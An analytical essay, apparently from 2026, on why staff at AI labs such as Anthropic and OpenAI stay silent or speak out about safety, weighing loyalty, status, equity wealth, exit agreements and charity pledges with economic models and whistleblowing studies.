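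While he worked at Anthropic, he compared its culture to a hive mind. He did not realize then that the company's distrust of other labs might be turning important partners into enemies, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage. After leaving, he talked with hundreds of people in the AI industry and the media. He came to think his earlier attitude toward Altman had been "far too cynical", as EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes him, and he urged his former colleagues to talk to more outsiders too.

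This is close to a firsthand account of motivated perception. Zarkesh noticed something odd about the culture while he was part of it, but recognized how it had affected his own judgment only after he left. His account also matches the prediction that believers must change their minds before they can criticize a former employer, although he may simply have needed the three months to write a 4,000-word letter.

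His account has the usual weakness of memoirs. Before he left, he had already lost confidence that Anthropic made the world better, so loyalty had not blinded him completely. People who quit also want to believe they were right to quit, and the people he met afterward may have influenced him as much as his colleagues once did, so he could have replaced one biased view of OpenAI with another.

Zarkesh also praised Anthropic for attracting altruistic people, for its research and for the sacrifices it had made for safety. Anthropic declined to comment on the letter. At about the same time, Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI development and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

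### Staff who stay silent because they agree

Most people at these companies have never criticized them in public, and many probably have no criticism to make. Researchers who consider a lab reckless can refuse to join it, or can leave, as many of OpenAI's safety staff did, so the people who remain should mostly approve of it. When the chief executive also says that AI is dangerous and that development should slow down, a worried employee may feel that he speaks for her.

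Outsiders have found this sincerity convincing. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, wrote that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the staff are genuinely concerned. But Shapira thinks this concern makes the company's mission hypocritical, because if people this worried build AI, everyone else can feel entitled to build it too.

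Sincere agreement can't be the whole explanation, because messages inside Anthropic show that some staff shared Coxon's view and discussed it freely among themselves but said very little in public. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote, and called that a good thing. Connor Leahy, who works for ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, thinks people had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. Neither loyalty nor money would explain that fear, which is about reputation. It may also explain why one resignation could set off so many statements, since each new speaker made the next one look less extreme.

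Outsiders also have a hard time telling agreement from motivated perception. An employee who has weighed the evidence and one who has avoided weighing it will both say, as Zarkesh might have in 2025, that the lab is doing its best.

A good survey of lab staff would be more informative than another resignation letter. AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers about risk, not about their employers. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees, who were presumably more concerned than most. In a useful survey, staff would report anonymously whether they had seen a safety decision they thought was wrong, whom they told, and what stopped them from going further. The survey would also record their rank, years at the company and equity holdings, and would include people who had left.

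The table below includes only people who spoke publicly. It leaves out staff who stayed silent and those who won an argument in a meeting and never needed to go public. Journalists are also more likely to report a post by a team leader than one by a new hire, so senior dissenters will seem more common than they are. Among the senior people in the table, those who made a sustained case against their own company had usually left it, while those still employed mostly criticized the technology or the race to develop it.

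| Case | Employed or departed | Seniority | Main target | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff letter, November 2023 | Employed | All levels | Own board | Altman returned |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Departing | Team co-leader | Own employer | Joined Anthropic |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Both; current OpenAI staff anonymous | Mixed | Own employers and industry | Press attention to confidentiality agreements |
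| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Departing | Team leader | State of the world | Wide attention |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Departing | Researcher | Own employer's advertising plans | Wide attention |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employed | Staff and top executives | Industry and government | More than 1,300 signatures |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Departing | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | Both of his employers and the race | Lost unvested Anthropic equity |
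| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, September 2026 | Employed | Team leaders | Technology and industry, with some criticism of Anthropic | No reported penalty |
| Elite researchers at OpenAI, 2026 | Employed | High professional standing | Own employer's political strategy | Brockman dropped a donation |
| David Robinson, September 2026 | Departed | Senior safety staff | Own employer | Article in The Atlantic |
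| Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, September and October 2026 | Employed, then dismissed | Safety researchers | Technology, industry and own employer | Fired; OpenAI cites mishandled information |
| Shaya Zarkesh, December 2026 | Departed | Team leader | Former employer | Anthropic declined to comment |

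## How wealth combines with loyalty, status and mission

By the end of 2026, many of the people who might criticize an AI lab no longer needed a salary from it. When Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, its roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). Any employees who kept quiet for fear of losing money should now speak more freely, but the money may change little for those kept quiet by loyalty or status. It could even make them more loyal to the company that made them rich.

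### Attachment in place of pay

Standard economic models assume that people work for money and dislike effort. In *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, Akerlof and Kranton (2005) added people's sense of who they are. One of their examples is West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It cuts off cadets' hair on the first day and spends four years teaching them to think of themselves as officers above all else. The Army can't easily observe effort in battle, so it wants officers who would feel bad about themselves if they held back.

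In their model, an employee's well-being, or utility, is

U = ln y − e + I(c) − t(c) × |E(c) − e|

Here y is her income and e is her effort. The logarithm, ln, means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The letter c is how she sees herself, as an insider who identifies with the firm or as an outsider who doesn't. I(c) is what she gains simply from seeing herself that way. E(c) is how hard an ideal insider or outsider would work, and t(c) is how much it bothers her to depart from that ideal.

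Suppose that hard work takes 1 unit of effort, coasting takes 0, and t is 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that the firm can see who works hard, although in the model it sees only revenue. An employee with no identity at stake will work hard if doing so raises ln y by at least 1, which means earning about 2.7 times what she would earn by coasting. An insider feels bad about coasting, so about 1.65 times is enough. An outsider feels foolish working hard for a firm she doesn't care about, so she needs about 4.5 times.

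In this version, identity and pay are substitutes. Akerlof and Kranton note that they can also be complements, because a firm whose insiders find effort easier may offer even larger rewards to get still more effort from them. So a lab's very large pay packages aren't evidence that its staff feel no attachment to it.

The model is about effort, but it can also be applied to dissent. If staff believe that an ideal insider protects the company, criticizing it lowers an insider's utility by t(c), and she could also lose I(c) if she is fired for it. But if they believe that an ideal insider reports every safety problem, staying silent lowers her utility by t(c). A lab could therefore have very loyal staff who object often, if it has taught them that loyal people object.

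Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled missions similarly in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. In their model, an employee's effort equals her bonus for success plus the value she personally places on success. If she has no better offer elsewhere, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and to her, or zero if she values it more. For example, if success is worth 0.6 to the employer and nothing to her, her bonus and effort are both 0.3. If success is instead worth 0.2 to her, the bonus falls to 0.2, but her effort rises to 0.4.

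When other employers compete hard for an employee, as they do for AI researchers, the market sets her bonus, minus the value she places on the mission. Besley and Ghatak also conclude that matching staff to a mission makes an organization more productive but harder to change, because people who joined for one mission resist when leaders adopt another. This suggests that a mission-driven lab should see most of its dissent when it revises its commitments.

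### A rule for when someone speaks

We can combine these ideas in a simple rule. Suppose an employee speaks out if

p × M > I + S + [ln W − ln(W − D)]

On the left, p is her estimate of the chance that a practice is wrong, and M is how much it would matter morally if it were. On the right, I is the harm to her identity from opposing her own group, S is the harm to her status, W is her wealth and D is the money she would put at risk. The term in brackets measures how much losing that money would hurt. This rule is only an illustration, and the units and most of the numbers below are made up.

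For an employee with $1 million in wealth and $800,000 at risk, the money term is ln 5, or 1.61. For an employee with $20 million in wealth and $2 million at risk, it is only 0.11, even though this employee could lose more than twice as much money. The table sets M at 4 and S at 0.5 for everyone.

| Employee | p | p × M | I | Money term | Total cost | Speaks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
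| $1m, $0.8m at risk | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.61 | 2.61 | No |
| $20m, $2m at risk | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.11 | Yes |
| $20m, $2m at risk, more loyal | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 2.11 | No |
| $20m, $2m at risk, less suspicious | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.11 | No |

Wealth frees the second employee to criticize her employer, but not the third, whose loyalty makes criticism too painful. The fourth finds criticism no more painful than the second does, but she doubts that anything is wrong. Identification could produce both obstacles in the same person, because motivated perception lowers p and attachment raises I.

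The money term depends only on the fraction of her wealth she could lose. Someone with $20 million who could lose $16 million also has a term of 1.61, so wealth held in her employer's shares leaves her less free to challenge her employer than the same amount in cash.

The rule also omits the chance that speaking up will change anything, and it treats its terms as independent when they probably aren't. Equity could raise I, for example, if getting rich makes an employee grateful.

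### Three possible effects of wealth

One hypothesis is that fear of losing money is the main obstacle to speaking up, so employees should do it more once they are wealthy. Another is that wealth removes only the financial obstacle, so loyalty and status still determine who speaks. A third is that owning equity makes employees identify more with their employer, so paying them in shares could make them quieter even after they are rich.

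| | Wealth frees people | Loyalty and status remain | Equity deepens identification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification after a large grant | Unchanged | Unchanged | Stronger |
| Dissent after staff sell shares for cash | Rises | Hardly changes | Rises only if loyalty fades as they own less |
| Wealthy staff most likely to speak | Anyone who sees a problem | Those with weaker loyalty or with standing elsewhere | Those who have sold, or who never held much |

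The best test would measure the same employees' shareholdings, savings, objections and identification with the company before and after they could sell their shares. Comparing rich and poor employees at one moment would be much less useful, because in most companies the rich ones also hold high rank.

Unusually, wealth at Anthropic may not follow seniority. Employees with options granted through 2023 pay an average of 52 cents a share to use them (the exercise price), compared with $83 a share at the listing. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told Reuters that early employees who started in very junior roles should end up better off than senior people who joined shortly before the listing, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. A researcher could therefore compare wealthy juniors with less wealthy seniors,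 but she would have to account for how long each had worked there, since early employees may have joined because they believed most strongly in the mission.

### Stock options and silence

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) is the main study of equity and whistleblowing. It examines how many stock options companies that misreported their finances gave to ordinary employees. Most such fraud overstates profits to push up the share price, so employees with options gain as long as it continues. The sample covered 663 firms that faced litigation between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017).

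CFO, a magazine for finance executives, gives the average number of options granted to rank-and-file staff as a percentage of all the company's shares.

| Firms | Options granted |
| --- | --- |
| Misreporting firms, until discovery | 2.49% |
| Comparison firms | 1.62% |
| Misreporting firms where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting firms where nobody did | 2.44% |

The last two rows cover only the violation period, so both figures can be lower than the 2.49 percent in the first row. Firms that avoided whistleblowing had granted 78 percent more options than firms that didn't. Fortune also reports that the rate of option grants fell by 32 percent once the fraud stopped.

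This fits the idea that options buy silence, but Posner (2016) notes that companies' intent to discourage whistleblowing is the researchers' theory. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. One puzzle is that few ordinary employees know how their company prepares its accounts, so a manager who wanted to silence those few would waste most of the money by giving options to everyone. Fast-growing firms may also grant more options and have newer staff who are less likely to recognize fraud.

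Even if options did reduce whistleblowing, we couldn't tell how from the data, because company records can show what staff owned but not how they felt. Employees may have calculated that reporting would cost them money, or the options may have made them feel like part of the firm.

In an experiment described in the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson asked 211 participants whether they would report a fraud. They varied whether the participant's options would vest soon or much later, and whether the options were "in the money", meaning that the share price was above the price at which the holder could buy.

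Participants whose options would vest soon were more willing to report when the options were profitable at the current share price. They had the most to lose, which suggests that money doesn't simply buy silence. Participants whose options would vest much later were more willing to report when the options were worth nothing at the current price.

Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it damages the company. They also found that many participants planned to sell their shares first, which is a less flattering explanation. Half of the option holders said they would sell if they discovered fraud, although trading on such knowledge is illegal. Scheetz and colleagues also cite Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), who found that people with unrestricted stock were less willing to report than people with stock they couldn't yet sell.

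All of this concerns fraud, which usually ruins the company once it comes out, so employees who must hold their shares for years have a reason to stop it early. But a lab that releases a model after too little testing may profit for years if nothing goes wrong, or if the harm falls on other people. Long vesting periods give staff less reason to object to such a release. The participants also only said what they would do, though many said they would commit a crime, which suggests they weren't all trying to look virtuous.

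### Does owning shares make people loyal?

In a 1987 study, Katherine Klein, an organizational psychologist, compared 37 companies with employee stock ownership plans. Staff were more committed where the company put more stock into their accounts each year and where managers believed in employee ownership. The percentage of the company that the plan owned made little difference. This suggests that receiving valuable shares affects people more than the idea of being an owner does. But successful companies can afford to contribute more stock, and people may feel committed to them because they are successful. Another limitation is that Klein measured commitment rather than identification.

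Ownership may also make employees more willing to challenge one another. In *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (2010), Freeman, Kruse and Blasi used a survey of more than 40,000 employees at 14 companies. Those whose pay depended more on company performance were more likely to say they would act if a colleague wasn't working properly. A lazy colleague costs every shareholder money, so both loyalty and self-interest support objecting. The finding is therefore little evidence of how employees would respond if they discovered something harmful that raises the share price.

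The link between self-interest and misconduct in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* is less reassuring in that situation, because shares give a selfish employee a reason to help her employer hide things even if she feels no loyalty to it.

None of these studies measured both employees' wealth and their identification with their employer, so we can't tell from them whether a rich employee who stays silent is protecting her money or her self-image.

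### When leaving could cost almost everything

In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then told former employees that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise. That July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

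Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign when he left that spring. He said the equity he expected to lose was about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times valued the equity at roughly $1.7 million. In the decision rule, losing 85 percent gives a money term of 1.90, higher than that of the employee with $1 million in the table. He refused anyway, and eventually kept the equity.

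So money doesn't always buy silence, even when nearly all of a person's savings are at stake. Kokotajlo had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, so his p was high and his I was probably low by then. But his case is a poor guide to how often people refuse, because outsiders heard much less from colleagues who signed. Those colleagues had promised not to criticize OpenAI, and some could have broken the agreement just by mentioning it.

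Exit agreements are particularly effective at preventing public dissent because they apply when loyalty starts to fade. An employee who dismissed her doubts for three years might start to take them seriously six months after resigning, but by then she would have already accepted money in exchange for not voicing them publicly.

### What lab staff can now sell

Anthropic's listing made this kind of pressure harder to apply, since a company can't easily cancel ordinary shares in a former employee's brokerage account. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed the first day at $97.17, up from $83. Hill estimated how the equity was spread among the staff.

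| Equity worth more than | Employees | Share of staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 5,100 | 96% |
| $10 million | 2,800 | 53% |
| $100 million | 600 | 11% |

These numbers come from a model, and the company's filing doesn't disclose individual holdings. Sacra, another research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Sacra assumed a slightly lower company value and counted only the equity people would keep if they resigned, which is more relevant to dissent.

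As of September 30, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested, according to IBTimes Australia. The other 39 percent would vest only if they stayed. The unvested share is probably much higher for most individuals, because at least 82 percent of current staff joined after the end of 2024, when Anthropic had only about 940 workers.

Suppose a recent hire has $10 million in equity, of which a fifth has vested, and no other savings. Getting fired would cost her $8 million, so her money term is 1.61, the same as for someone who could lose $800,000 out of $1 million. The terms are equal because the logarithm depends only on the fraction lost, which is 80 percent in both cases. But she would still have $2 million, compared with the other person's $200,000, so her term probably overstates how trapped she would feel.

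A researcher in demand could also recover some of that loss from another lab. Curi reports that elite researchers can negotiate perks such as favorable vesting schedules, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety to keep such people. In December 2025, OpenAI decided to drop the six-month wait before new employees' equity starts vesting. Coxon lost all equity by leaving Anthropic after four months. If the wait affects when people object, new employees at OpenAI should object earlier than those at Anthropic, but the two companies differ in too many other ways for a simple comparison to show whether it does.

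Even vested shares take time to turn into cash. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its next results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most need a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees.

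Selling shares reduces how much money an employee could lose in a scandal. Suppose an employee's entire $10 million is in vested Anthropic shares, and she knows something that would halve the share price if it became public. Speaking out before she sells anything would cost her $5 million, a money term of 0.69. If she had already sold 45 percent and kept the cash, it would cost her $2.75 million, a money term of 0.32. If the theory that wealth frees people is right, we should expect more dissent after the second selling window than in the weeks after the listing.

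The trading plans also stop employees from selling as soon as they discover a problem and reporting it afterwards, which is what many participants in the options experiment said they would do. Some employees would then have to report at their own expense, and might not. But the plans are partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive matters with staff more openly. If executives do, more people will know enough to object internally.

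OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to go public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially in June 2026 without setting a date. By November it had delayed its plans, and Brockman said he thought it would be ready in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). Until it lists, staff depend mainly on share sales that the company arranges, such as one in October 2025 in which current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Arranging the sales also lets the company decide who takes part. Until June 2024, OpenAI's policies allowed it to treat former employees worse than current ones, and it dropped those policies only after criticism.

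If money is the main obstacle to speaking out, Anthropic's staff should become more outspoken than OpenAI's during 2027. But such a difference would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 and Anthropic's chief executive was publicly calling for a slower pace.

### Votes as well as money

Equity can also give employees a formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public share sale, describes several classes of stock. Non-founder employees hold Class E shares, which let them vote on a narrow set of issues, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, can choose a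 majority of the board.

According to thezvi's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Staff could therefore oppose the founders by refusing to support them against the trustees, without talking to a journalist. But very loyal staff could also help the founders remove one of the main checks on the company. OpenAI staff used this kind of power informally in their 2023 revolt against the board.

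### Turning down more money

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at other labs pay packages that reportedly exceeded $100 million. Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down. Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that the best they could hope for at Meta was to make money, whereas at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. This matches the prediction of Besley and Ghatak's model that people will accept less than the market would pay when they care about the work.

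But some of those who refused may not have been making a sacrifice. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, roughly 28 times as much. Suppose a researcher with $5 million in Anthropic equity turned down $100 million. Even if new share issues had halved the growth in the value of her stake, it would have reached about $70 million. She couldn't have known this in 2025, but many people at Anthropic expected AI to become enormously valuable. We also know about the refusals mainly from executives, who have an incentive to say that their staff can't be bought.

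Refusing such an offer could make a researcher either less or more likely to dissent later. Like the bankers' long hours, the sacrifice gives her a motive to defend the employer she made it for. Her managers can also infer from it, as from the zookeepers' calling, that she probably won't leave. But she has shown that money doesn't decide where she works, so if she came to think the lab had abandoned its purpose, a large unvested grant might not keep her there. The refusals show that a mission can outweigh money, but not whether it makes people more or less obedient.

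### Shares promised to charity

Many Anthropic employees plan to give much of their equity away. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged 80 percent of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Under Anthropic's especially generous early terms, an employee could pledge up to half of her equity grant, and the company would add three shares for each one she gave.

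Pledges like these complicate the idea that wealth frees employees to challenge their employer. An early employee with $20 million in shares might pledge half. If the company adds $30 million, the charities expect $40 million and she keeps $10 million. If she then says something in public that lowers the share price by 1 percent, she loses $100,000, which she would hardly notice. The charities lose $400,000, which she will see as 80 deaths if she thinks a good charity can save a life for $5,000.

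In the decision rule, the pledge leaves her money term close to zero but adds a moral reason not to speak. It could silence someone who cares nothing for luxury and feels little loyalty to the company, because the company's share price now determines how much she can give to the causes she cares about. The more altruistic she is, the more the share price matters to her. The pledge also gives her a motive to doubt evidence against the lab, since she would do less good if she turned out to be wrong about the lab.

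This cost may be mostly imaginary. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills, yet ten weeks later Anthropic sold its shares for more than the range it had first proposed. The price might have been higher without his resignation, but there is no sign that even such a famous one lowered the company's value much. Once a charity has sold the shares, the donor can also criticize the lab without costing the charity anything, and some of the money may go to groups whose work is to criticize AI companies.
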